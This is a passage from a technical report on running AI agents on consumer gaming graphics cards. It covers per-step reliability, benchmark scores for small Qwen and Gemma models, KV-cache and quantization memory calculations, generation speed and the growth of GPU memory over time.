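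Keeping a running total is an artificial task that an agent could hand to a short program, and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake. But the researchers also examined failed runs from more realistic benchmarks. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop, a test of online shopping, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. These estimates depend on subjective judgements about which steps were wrong.

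### Reliability measured on a gaming card

*When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) is the most relevant controlled comparison for gaming hardware. It tested 15 open-weight models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on a single RTX 5060 Ti, a gaming card with 16 GB of memory. In the harder of its two tasks, the model handled a customer's five orders. At each step the customer asked for one change, and the model had to reply with exactly the right tool call. About half the requests referred to earlier ones, such as "add two mugs to that same order". The tools returned only "ok", so the model had to keep track of the orders itself.

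Every model got the same 15 conversations of 150 steps. The table shows results for eight of them, with horizon lengths calculated from the formula.

| Model | Steps right | Horizon length at 50% success | Completed any 50-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.5% | 4 | No |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 91.5% | 8 | No |
| Ministral 3 3B | 95.1% | 14 | No |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.8% | 13 | Yes |
| Ministral 3 8B | 97.0% | 23 | Yes |
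| Qwen3 14B | 96.9% | 22 | Yes |
| Ministral 3 14B | 97.8% | 31 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 98.8% | 56 | Yes |

The apparent minimum size depended on the length of the task. All 15 models completed at least one 10-step task. At 20 steps, only two 1B models failed every time. At 50 steps, only six models ever succeeded, all with at least 8 billion parameters.

The 3B Ministral model failed all 15 of its 50-step runs, but this is compatible with a smooth decline, so the 50-step results alone don't show that the task requires an 8B model. At 95.1 percent per step, the 3B model should complete 50 steps about 8 percent of the time, which leaves a better than one in four chance of no successes in 15 runs.

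Within each family, the error rate fell steadily as size increased. From Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, size grew 23-fold and the error rate fell about fivefold. From Ministral 3 3B to 14B, size grew almost fivefold and the error rate fell by a little more than half. Both results are close to a square-root rule, under which quadrupling the parameters halves the error rate and doubles the horizon. The exponent is very uncertain because there were only 15 runs per model.

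Training also made a large difference. Ministral 3 3B did slightly better than Qwen3 8B with less than half the parameters. The type of task mattered too. Qwen3 8B got 99.8 percent of steps right when it only had to keep a running total of an order, and 94.8 percent in the task with tools.

The formula fits these results only roughly. In the easier task, the success rates of several mid-sized models differed from its predictions by 30 to 45 percentage points at some lengths, because the models made their errors later than a constant error rate would imply. Siraj and Barbati gave no credit for recovering from errors, so the horizons would probably be longer in work where the agent can see and fix its mistakes.

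### Scores within one model family

Published benchmarks cover more realistic work. The table compares models within two 2026 families, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4, on one short-answer test and two agentic ones. Tau2 simulates customer service, where the agent must talk to a user, call tools and follow a company's rules. BFCL-V4 tests whether a model calls the right functions, in tasks ranging from single calls to longer exchanges.

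The scores for the 4B, 9B and larger Qwen3.5 models come from Qwen. Mirai, which distributes a compressed version of the 2B model, reproduces Alibaba's scores for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. The Gemma scores come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*. The two smallest Gemma models keep many of their parameters in lookup tables, so the table gives their sizes with and without those parameters.

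| Model | Parameters | GPQA | Tau2 | BFCL-V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.8B | 11.9 | 11.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2B | 51.6 | 48.8 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 76.2 | 79.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B | 81.7 | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 85.5 | 79.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122B | 86.6 | 79.5 | 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5.1B (2.3B without tables) | 43.4 | 24.5 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B (4.5B without tables) | 58.6 | 42.2 | – |
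| Gemma 4 12B | 12B | 78.8 | 69.0 | – |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25B | 82.3 | 68.2 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 84.3 | 76.9 | – |

As Gemma 4 models shrink, their scores on the agentic benchmark Tau2 fall at almost the same rate as their GPQA scores, once GPQA is corrected for guessing. Guessing earns 25 points on GPQA and presumably almost nothing on Tau2. After subtracting those 25 points from each model's score, E2B gets 31 percent of the 31B model's GPQA score, E4B gets 57 percent and the 12B model gets 91 percent. On Tau2, they get 32, 55 and 90 percent. Without the correction, E2B gets 51 percent of the 31B model's GPQA score, which makes agentic ability appear to fall faster.

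But whether agentic scores fall faster than short-answer scores depends on the short-answer test. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, E2B keeps about two-thirds of the 31B model's score even after the same kind of correction. Agentic scores fall faster than scores on that test. In the Qwen family, the 2B model keeps 62 percent of the 27B model's Tau2 score but only 44 percent of its corrected GPQA score, so the agentic score falls more slowly.

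#### A break or a slope

Tau2 doesn't seem to have a hard minimum model size near 4B, although Qwen3.5's scores rise from about 12 at 0.8B to 80 at 4B, then stay level up to 122B. If there were a hard minimum, better training shouldn't have changed where the scores rise, and Gemma's should rise sharply at a similar size. But Qwen3-4B-2507 scored 43.2, so the score at 4B almost doubled in seven months. Even Qwen3.5-2B beats that older model on both agentic tests, although it trailed it on the 13 other scores in the backtest of the Densing Law. Gemma's scores climb gradually from its smallest model to its largest.

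A level score from 4B to 122B also suggests that the test no longer measures what larger models do better. Qwen trained these models with reinforcement learning in very many simulated agent environments, and some may have resembled Tau2. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score still rises from 41.6 percent at 27B to 49.4 at 122B and 52.5 at 397B. The contrast is sharper for Qwen3.5-2B, which scores 69 percent on Tau2 and 3.8 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, according to Artificial Analysis data republished in Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 2B (Reasoning)* (2026). Customer service with a fixed set of tools evidently needs a much smaller model than open-ended work in a terminal.

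Small models are also weaker at handling long texts. On a test of finding particular items in 128,000 tokens of text, Gemma 4 12B scores 43.4 percent and the 31B model scores 66.4 percent, a much wider gap than on Tau2. Agents need this ability after reading many files and tool results, so short agentic tests may overstate how capable small models are.

Independent tests also show that, among small models, newer training helped the larger ones more. According to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026), Intelligence Index scores rose from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5 by 2.5 points for the smallest model, 3 at 2B, 9 at 4B and 15 at 9B. The model size required for agentic work may therefore fall more slowly once it reaches a few billion parameters.

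Training still makes a large difference among models that nearly fill a gaming card's memory. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B 44 points on its index of agentic tests and Gemma 4 26B A4B 32, although the two have similar numbers of active parameters. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores only 1.4 points higher than Qwen3.6-27B on GPQA but 20 points higher on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer (84.3 versus 63.9).

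These results make a hard minimum size above 27B very unlikely for the kinds of agentic work that 27B models already do well. They can't rule out such a minimum for work that no small model can yet do, such as most of Terminal-Bench 4.1.

#### The older dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar argument about emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. This looked like evidence that some abilities need a minimum model size.

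Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring had created many of the jumps. If all ten tokens of an answer must be right, raising the accuracy per token from 80 to 90 to 95 percent raises the score from 11 to 35 to 60 percent. With partial credit, the improvement often looked gradual.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) argues that some ability thresholds are real. On some tests, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even when the researchers used smoother scoring. Because these thresholds are in loss rather than size, a smaller model could cross them with more training. This fits a minimum size that falls over time better than a fixed one.

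All-or-nothing scoring is usually right for agents because a user wants the whole task done, but it can't show whether the underlying ability has a threshold.

### Small agents trained for particular work

Developers can make up for much of a model's smaller size by training it on the kind of work it will do. *AgenticQwen* (2026) reports that three rounds of training on generated tool-use tasks raised an 8B model's average score from 23.8 to 47.4, close to that of Qwen3-235B. A 30B mixture-of-experts model with the same training averaged 50.2, less than 3 points higher with nearly four times as many stored parameters.

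*AgentCPM-Explore*, the 4B search agent that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowseComp, started as an ordinary 4B Qwen3 model. Its developers merged model weights, filtered noise out of the reward signal used in reinforcement learning, and condensed the information in the agent's context. The resulting model could still improve at the same size. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) reports that 50 further steps of reinforcement learning on long documents added 7.0 points on BrowseComp and 4.8 points on GAIA, with a GAIA question counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

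*Learning to Explore* (2026) reports that a 2B model beat much larger models after training taught it when to explore its surroundings before acting. The tests included ALFWorld, WebShop and tasks that involved operating phones and computers.

The smallest agents come from *ZeroHero* (2026), which trained models with fewer than 10 million parameters from scratch on demonstrations from larger models. The agents worked in three simulated environments that require understanding and writing language over several steps. In some cases they succeeded more often than the larger models, which had up to 30 billion parameters. So multi-step work with language has no general minimum size near that of today's consumer-GPU models.

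These tiny models can handle only a narrow range of tasks. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 10 million parameters can hold about 4.5 MB of information, which may be plenty for one simulated environment but is far too little for the programming languages, libraries and conventions that a general coding agent encounters. The 2B to 8B agents handle a much wider range, but their developers mostly tested them on the kinds of tasks they had trained them for. Nobody has shown that one 4B model can match a frontier model across research, coding and office work.

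The software around the model also matters, and seems to matter more for small models. *EffGen* (2026) reports that a framework designed for small agents improved success rates by 13.2 percent on average for 1.5B models and by 6.0 percent for 32B models. Wang and Woisetschläger (2026), in *Agentic Performance at the Edge*, studied models of around 8B or smaller and concluded that quality depended on how well the model and its tools worked together, not simply on parameter count.

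#### What reinforcement learning can add

A base model's reasoning ability may limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached this conclusion by comparing several versions of a 7B math model on the share of problems each could solve at least once in many attempts. It also concluded that distillation from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning.

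That limit may matter less for long agentic tasks than for difficult math problems. Reinforcement learning can still make a model reliable at steps it previously got right only some of the time. Raising the per-step success rate p from 0.9 to 0.999 extends the model's horizon from 7 steps to 693 without teaching it any new kind of step. The limit still matters when a task includes a step that the base model almost never gets right.

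### Learning from much stronger models

The smallest models apparently can't absorb everything a frontier model does, so distillation may not let them keep up with the frontier. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning examples or from larger teacher models. They did better with shorter, simpler examples. Mixing long and short examples, or examples from large and small teachers, worked better than using either type alone.

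This difficulty, known as the capacity gap, can come from a mismatch between teacher and student in reasoning style as well as in size, according to *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). The paper adds that earlier studies had not examined how much the gap matters under realistic conditions. If style is the main problem, a developer could solve it by rewriting the teacher's examples, without making the student larger.

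*TeacherGRPO* (2026) tries something similar by adapting the teacher to the student before distillation. It was tested with Qwen teachers about six times as large as their students and Gemma teachers about four times as large. The method has not been tested on larger pairs, such as a 7B teacher and a 1.5B student, and the four benchmarks tested reasoning, not agentic work.

None of this is strong evidence of a barrier for gaming cards. The models that struggled had at most 3 billion parameters, about a twentieth of what a 32 GB card can hold at 4 bits. The success of the tiny *ZeroHero* agents also suggests that a student can learn from a far larger teacher if the job is narrow enough. But the size ratio between a frontier model with trillions of parameters and a 30B student is larger than for the pairs in *TeacherGRPO*, so the difficulty could return. In that case, it might work better to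 train the student on the output of a mid-sized model that has itself learned from a larger one.

### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should rely mainly on small models because they are cheaper and good enough for most of the work. Agents usually send all their requests to one large general-purpose model, although most requests are fairly simple. The paper also outlines a way to convert existing agents to use small models.

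*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, takes the same position. It argues that coordination and data transfer, not a lack of broad knowledge, usually limit agents that have tools and a fixed workflow. It therefore recommends using small models by default and keeping large ones for the hardest cases, such as complex reasoning, safety-critical judgements and work with very long texts.

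The results for specialised agents support much of this. Siraj and Barbati object that comparing the cost of single requests is misleading because failed tasks use energy too, so they measured energy per completed task. When the models kept a running total over 20 steps, a 3B model used about a tenth as much energy as a 27B model. At 100 steps, an 8B model used about a quarter as much energy as a 1.7B model, which failed far more often. In the harder task with tools, the 27B model used the least energy beyond about 50 to 60 steps.

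They agree that small models are the better choice for short tasks and suggest breaking long tasks into parts that someone can check separately. For tasks that must succeed the first time, the maximum length depends on the type of work. At the measured error rates and a required success rate of at least 90 percent, the 27B model could keep a running total for about 230 steps, but no model could go beyond about nine steps of the task with tools. When no model is reliable enough, the researchers suggest changing the task, for example by having a person confirm each irreversible action.

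A high share of easy requests also says little about how many tasks a small model can finish. Take a 50-step task with 45 easy steps and 5 hard ones, and suppose a small model gets easy steps right 99.9 percent of the time and hard ones 80 percent. Its chance of completing the task without an error is

0.999^45 × 0.8^5 ≈ 0.31

Such a model could handle 90 percent of the requests almost perfectly and still fail more than two-thirds of the tasks. A company can solve most of this problem by sending the five hard steps to a frontier model, but someone who uses only a gaming card doesn't have that option. Small models could therefore handle most of the requests that agents make while the lag on difficult tasks stays the same.

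## Memory measurements: what fits on a card while an agent works

To run an agent on a gaming card, the owner has to fit the model's weights, its KV cache and some working space for the software into the card's memory. The weights take up this many bytes:

parameters × bits per parameter / 8

The size of the cache depends on how the model uses attention, the mechanism by which it looks back at earlier text. With standard attention, the cache takes

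2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

Each layer keeps two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To write the next token, the model uses the keys to work out which earlier tokens matter and combines the values of those tokens. It does this in several parallel units called heads, and the head size is the length of the key or value in one head.

### A 27B model on 24 GB and 32 GB cards

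Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.8-27B, of which 16 use standard attention, with 4 KV heads of size 256. At 2 bytes per number, each token therefore adds

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes

to the cache. That comes to 0.5 GB for 8,000 tokens and 8.4 GB for 128,000.

By the first formula, 27 billion parameters at 4 bits take 13.5 GB, but the files people download are larger. Popular AI lists 17.1 GB for the usual 4-bit version, an average of about 5 bits per parameter, and 15.7 GB for a more compact one. Part of the difference comes from scale factors, which convert the stored integers back into weights. According to the model-hosting company FriendliAI, a format with one scale for every 128 weights uses about 4.1 bits per weight, and a more accurate format with one for every 16 weights uses about 4.5. Developers also keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision.

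The table uses the 17.1 GB file and the 2 GB of software overhead that Epoch AI assumed in its study of gaming cards.

| | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 17.1 GB | 17.1 GB |
| KV cache at 16 bits | 0.5 GB | 8.4 GB |
| Software overhead | 2 GB | 2 GB |
| Total | 19.6 GB | 27.5 GB |
| Left on a 24 GB card | 4.4 GB | 3.5 GB too little |
| Left on a 32 GB card | 12.4 GB | 4.5 GB |

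So the 24 GB card runs out of memory at about 75,000 tokens and the 32 GB card at about 197,000. The actual limits could be higher, because graphics cards hold about 7 percent more than their labels suggest when measured in the gigabytes used for file sizes, or lower, because image input and some methods of speeding up the model need extra memory.

Qwen3.8-27B wrote an average of 110,000 tokens per task in the evaluations mentioned earlier. On a 24 GB card, an average task could therefore overflow the cache unless the software discards or condenses old text, or stores the cache in fewer bits.

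### How newer designs shrink the cache

Epoch AI's 2025 study set aside about 7 GB of memory for 8,000 tokens of context, about 13 times what Qwen3.8-27B needs. If all 64 of Qwen3.8-27B's layers used standard attention, 128,000 tokens would take 33.6 GB. The largest gaming card has less memory than that, even without counting the space needed for the model's weights.

The other 48 layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the text and updates it with each new token. Based on the dimensions Qwen publishes, the summaries contain 48 × 48 × 128 × 128 numbers, which take up about 75 MB at 2 bytes each, however much the agent has read. Marie (2026), in *Qwen3.5 Medium Models*, credits the same design for the small cache of the Qwen3.5 models. A fixed-size summary can't keep every detail of a long text, which is a good reason to retain standard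 attention in every fourth layer.

Several other methods also save memory, and developers can combine most of them. The table gives an example of each.

| Method | What the model stores | Example of the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Shared KV heads | One key and value for a group of heads | Sixfold in Qwen3.8-27B, where 24 heads share 4 KV heads |
| Linear attention | A fixed-size summary in some layers | About fourfold in Qwen3.8-27B |
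| Sliding window | Only the latest tokens in some layers | Nearly sixfold at 128,000 tokens, if five of every six layers keep 1,024 tokens |
| Compressed cache | One short list from which the model rebuilds keys and values | DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, against 2,048 in a standard layer of Qwen3.8-27B |
| Quantized cache | The same numbers in fewer bits | Twofold at 8 bits, fourfold at 4 |

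Sliding windows work because much of the text a model uses to predict the next word is nearby. The layers without a window still have to keep anything the agent read long ago, such as a function definition from the first file it opened.

The recipe for Qwen3.6-27B in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, stores the cache at 8 bits for texts of up to 262,144 tokens. At 8 bits, the 128,000-token cache in the worked example shrinks to 4.2 GB and the total to 23.3 GB, which just fits on a 24 GB card.

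Mixture-of-experts models can have even smaller caches. FriendliAI lists 40 layers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 10 of which use standard attention with only 2 KV heads each. If the heads are the same size as in the 27B model, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes 2.6 GB. Qwen4-35B-A3B adds sparse attention, in which each new token attends to only some earlier tokens. According to TrustList, combining sparse attention with this design shrinks the cache further on long texts.

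An agent that runs several requests at once needs a separate cache for each. With linear attention, each request also needs its own set of summaries. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ* warns that running more requests at once reduces the length of text the model can handle.

Earlier reductions have left little of the original cache to remove. With the cache of Qwen3.8-27B at 128,000 tokens, a 32 GB card has room for about 35 billion parameters at 5 bits each, close to the size of the models people now run on it. Eliminating that cache entirely would free 8.4 GB, enough for about 13 billion more parameters.

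### Does heavy training make quantization worse?

Quantizing a finished model rounds its weights, and the rounding errors make its predictions worse. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, found that heavily trained models lose more. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, quantized them and measured how much the loss rose. The increase followed

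δ = C × (D^γ₁ / N^γ₂) × e^(−P/γ₃)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and P the number of bits per weight after quantization. The other letters are fitted constants. Since γ₁ and γ₂ came out similar, the damage depends mainly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more text packs more information into its weights, so the same rounding error does more harm.

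The formula implies that, beyond some amount of text, further training improves the original model but makes the quantized version worse. This could undermine the growth in capability density, which Xiao and colleagues attribute mostly to more and better training text. Kumar and colleagues trained models on up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000.

Later work suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), which also tested small models, reports similar quantization errors after training on anywhere from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens. The error rose sharply when the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, fell towards the end of training. Changing the peak learning rate mattered more than the length of training, and some settings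 gave both a lower loss and a smaller quantization error.

Too much training may still do harm under some conditions. *LLMs as Noisy Channels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a formula for when compressed or over-trained models can get worse. It treats a model as a radio channel, with size as bandwidth, training data as signal and training imperfections as noise. Fitted on small models and short runs, the formula correctly predicted the behaviour of a model nearly twice as large, trained on twice as many tokens. That is a much shorter extrapolation than the one from Kumar and colleagues' experiments to a 27B model.

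Developers can also quantize a model themselves and let it adapt to the lower precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* points out that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, so home users run the same weights that benchmark testers use.

### Agents at 4 bits

A short-answer test may miss damage that builds up over many steps. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested six Qwen and Gemma models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on Tau2, the customer-service benchmark. No model's final score changed significantly. But in the telecom tasks, while Gemma 4 31B's score fell only from 66.7 percent at 16 bits to 65.4 percent at 4 bits, the share of its tool calls that named an unavailable tool rose from 19.5 to 38.3 percent.

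Nearly all of these calls named real tools that only the customer could use, such as the airplane-mode switch on the customer's phone. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes less often. Quantization seems to change decisions that were already close, so it makes a model's existing errors more frequent without adding many new kinds.

The score stayed flat because Tau2 allows ten failed calls per task, and the model recovered from failures equally often at both precisions. When Jang and colleagues rescored the logs, counting a task as failed after more than two bad calls, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind the 16-bit version. The same loss could appear in real jobs that allow few retries or include irreversible actions. Prompting the model with a list of available tools after each failed call raised the 4-bit score to 71.3 percent, higher than the 16-bit model had scored without the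 prompt.

Qwen3.6-27B showed no such damage. Its share of calls to unavailable tools was 0.38 percent at 16 bits and 0.47 percent at 4 bits, and it completed about 96 percent of the telecom tasks at both. Quantization apparently does little to increase a particular mistake if the model rarely makes it to begin with.

Coding results are less reassuring. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on competition problems, letting them run and revise their programs. It compared each 16-bit model with versions quantized to 4 bits by two methods and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. But all six quantized Qwen2.5-Coder versions scored lower than their originals. The 32B model fell from 13.9 percent to about 11, so it solved roughly a fifth fewer problems. These older models solved too few problems for the test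 to show whether a drop of that size is real.

Quantization also changed how the models solved problems. Over three runs, the original 7B model solved 17 problems without testing its code and 10 after testing it. One 4-bit version solved none without testing and 25 after testing. Running code therefore made up for most of what the model lost, but it took extra steps.

The largest reported losses come from an earlier study by Dong et al. (2025), which covered twelve agentic tasks. According to the summary in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026), 4-bit models lost 1 to 3 percent on tool use and planning workflows, but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications.

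This evidence suggests that a high-density model can be stored at 4 bits with little loss. Qwen3.6-27B was one of the most capable models of its size, and it lost almost nothing on Tau2. But it completes 96 percent of that test, which leaves little room for a difference to show, so the loss on harder work could be larger. Most of the agentic scores in earlier sections come from full-precision models, and the 4-bit versions will probably do somewhat worse.

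### Why little is left below 4 bits

Storing Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits instead of 16 makes it 3.2 times smaller, and going from 4 bits to 2 could at most halve that size.

Accuracy falls quickly between 3 and 2 bits if developers quantize a finished model. In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models with 7 to 11 billion parameters at six precisions. The models answered requests in Polish by calling English-language weather tools, often in chains where each call depended on the last. Between the 3-bit and 2-bit versions, success rates fell from 71.6 to 4.5 percent for the 11B model, from 46.3 to 14.9 percent for the 7B model and from 22.4 to 1.5 percent for the 8B model.

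At 2 bits, the 11B model usually made up an answer at the first step, while the 7B model wrote thousands of tokens before failing. In Prejzner's first run, the collapse appeared to happen between 4 and 3 bits, but this was because the scoring rule penalized harmless rounding. After the correction, 3 bits looked usable for these short tasks.

A model can tolerate fewer bits if its developers train it for them. Kumar and colleagues also trained models with low-precision weights from the start, and found that each behaved like a full-precision model with fewer parameters:

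N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

This formula shows what happens when memory is fixed. The table assumes 16 GB for weights and, for illustration, sets γ to 2.7 bits.

| Bits per parameter | Parameters that fit | Full-precision equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8B | 8B |
| 8 | 16B | 15B |
| 4 | 32B | 25B |
| 2 | 64B | 33B |
| 1 | 128B | 40B |

Going from 16 bits to 4 triples the equivalent size, while going from 4 bits to 1 multiplies it by only 1.6. If the size needed for agentic work halves every six months, the step from 4 bits to 1 equals about four months of progress, and developers can take it only once.

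The exact numbers depend on γ and on the form of the equation. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), a study of training with very few bits, also uses a curve in which each additional bit helps less than the last. But *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) notes that other researchers treat low precision as a separate error added to the loss. With that form of the equation, extra parameters don't necessarily make up for the missing bits.

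Bonsai 2 is a version of Qwen3.8-27B whose weights take only three values. Its file is 7.2 GB, small enough for a 12 GB gaming card. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, found that it generated text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version. In his test of routing requests, it got 12 of 47 right, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version, and the whole difference came from one field of the answer. This is a single small test, but the loss is large for a model that most people would choose for its quality.

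Nvidia designed Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, a 74B model, to fit on a 24 GB card with a context of 128,000 tokens. Bartlett's *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (2026) confirms that it fits, with about 2.4 GB to spare. The weights must average no more than 2.5 bits each, unless part of the model is stored outside the card's memory. So a gaming card can now hold about twice as many parameters as it could at 4 bits. This is a gain only if the model beats a good 4-bit 35B model on agentic work, since the two take up about the same memory.

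### Keeping weights in system memory

A mixture-of-experts model can run on a card that holds only part of it. Usually, the card holds the attention layers and other parts used for every token, while system memory holds most of the experts. The CPU can run those experts from there, which avoids copying them to the card for every token.

A PC's main memory is much slower than a graphics card's. The desktop PC in Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* has 64 GB of DDR5-5200 memory, which can deliver about 83 GB per second. The RTX 5090 in that PC reads its own memory at 1.8 TB per second, more than 20 times as fast.

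At 4.5 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes about 69 GB, so on this machine 24 GB could go on the card and 45 GB in system memory. Each token uses 10 billion parameters, or 5.6 GB, and about 3.7 GB of that would come from system memory, which limits generation to at most 22 tokens per second. A dense model with 45 GB in system memory would have to read all of it for every token and couldn't reach 2 tokens per second.

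Much larger models will also run if the computer has enough memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) reports that Axel Labs ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090 and a large amount of system memory, at the precision in which DeepSeek released it. The site lists the model at 748 billion parameters rather than the 552 billion given earlier, perhaps because it counts additional parts such as lookup tables. At either size, the model needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory, several times what a gaming PC usually has. If all 16 billion active parameters were read from memory as slow as the desktop's, the model could generate at most about 10 tokens per second at 4 bits.

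Offloading therefore weakens the link between a card's memory and the largest model its owner can run, mainly for people who buy a lot of system memory and are willing to wait.

### How long a million tokens take

Generation speed has a simple upper limit even when the whole model fits on the card. To produce a token, the card must read every active weight once, and the KV cache as well:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

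The 17.1 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B on an RTX 5090 is limited to about 105 tokens per second with an empty cache, and to about 71 when the card must also read 128,000 tokens of standard 16-bit cache.

Actual speeds are lower. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports 30 to 40 tokens per second for the dense Qwen3.6-27B on an RTX 4090, whose bandwidth of about 1 TB per second would allow nearly 60. The table shows how long a million tokens would take, using the calculated limits for the RTX 5090 and reported speeds for the other cards.

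| Card and model | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, Qwen3.8-27B, empty cache (limit) | 105 | 2.6 hours |
| RTX 5090, Qwen3.8-27B, 128,000 tokens in cache (limit) | 71 | 3.9 hours |
| RTX 4090, Qwen3.6-27B | 30 to 40 | 7 to 9 hours |
| RTX 3090, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 112 | 2.5 hours |
| RTX 3090, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | about 90 | 3.1 hours |
| RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 47 to 51 | 5.4 to 5.9 hours |

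The mixture-of-experts model runs about three times as fast as the dense one, even on an older card. But Intelligibberish recommends the 27B model for coding agents because it writes better code. Speed drops by different amounts as the context grows. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt still ran at 82 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens in its cache, while large models on a laptop lost 30 to 50 percent of their speed after about 10,000 tokens.

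Qwen3.8-27B uses about a million tokens for nine average tasks. At 30 to 40 tokens per second, each task takes 46 to 61 minutes. Running an RTX 4090 for eight hours overnight therefore allows about nine attempts at a task. That is enough to benefit from retries, but far fewer than the 169 attempts in the earlier example of a long task without checks.

Developers can partly get around the bandwidth limit. Qwen3.8-27B supports multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens and then checks them together, so it reads the weights once for the whole group. If it keeps two tokens per pass on average, a million tokens take roughly half as long. The method needs extra memory, and Tom's Hardware found that some of its test systems didn't have enough. Running several agents side by side also lets them share each read of the weights, but each agent needs its own cache, so on a 24 GB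 card they would all have to work with much shorter texts.

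## Hardware records: how fast consumer GPU memory has grown

Smaller caches and lower precision make better use of a gaming card's memory, but only a new card adds memory. Nvidia launches a new top gaming card about every two years, and it doesn't always have more memory than the last one. The table lists the top cards since 2010 in GeForce, Nvidia's gaming brand, excluding cards with two processors and the more expensive Titan line.

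| Card | Launch | Memory | Launch price | Price per GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 480 | March 2010 | 1.5 GB | $499 | $333 |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | 1.5 GB | $499 | $333 |
| GTX 680 | March 2012 | 2 GB | $499 | $250 |
| GTX 780 Ti | November 2013 | 3 GB | $699 | $233 |
| GTX 980 Ti | June 2015 | 6 GB | $649 | $108 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | $699 | $64 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 GB | $999 | $91 |
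| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 GB | $1,499 | $62 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | $1,599 | $67 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | $1,999 | $62 |

The memory sizes of the first and last cards in the series come from Nvidia's specification pages, *GeForce GTX 480* and *GeForce RTX 5090*. The GTX 1080 Ti's 11 GB of memory and $699 price come from Nvidia's announcement, *Introducing The GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, The World’s Fastest Gaming GPU* (Burnes, 2017).

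The launch price per gigabyte fell sharply until 2017 and has barely changed since. The RTX 5090 has 21 GB more than the GTX 1080 Ti and cost $1,300 more at launch, so the extra memory came mainly from buyers spending more per card. The trend is slightly better after adjusting for inflation, since general prices rose by about 30 percent over the same period. Cheaper cards show the same pattern. The 12 GB RTX 3060 launched at $329 in 2021 and the 16 GB version of the RTX 5060 Ti at $429 in 2025, both about $27 per gigabyte.

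Memory bandwidth and capacity both grew by a factor of 2.9 between the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 5090, with bandwidth rising from 616 GB per second to about 1.8 TB per second. A dense model that fills the newer card can therefore generate text about as fast as one that filled the older card.

### How the choice of dates changes the doubling time

If memory grows from M₁ to M₂ in t years, its doubling time is

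t × ln 2 / ln(M₂ / M₁)

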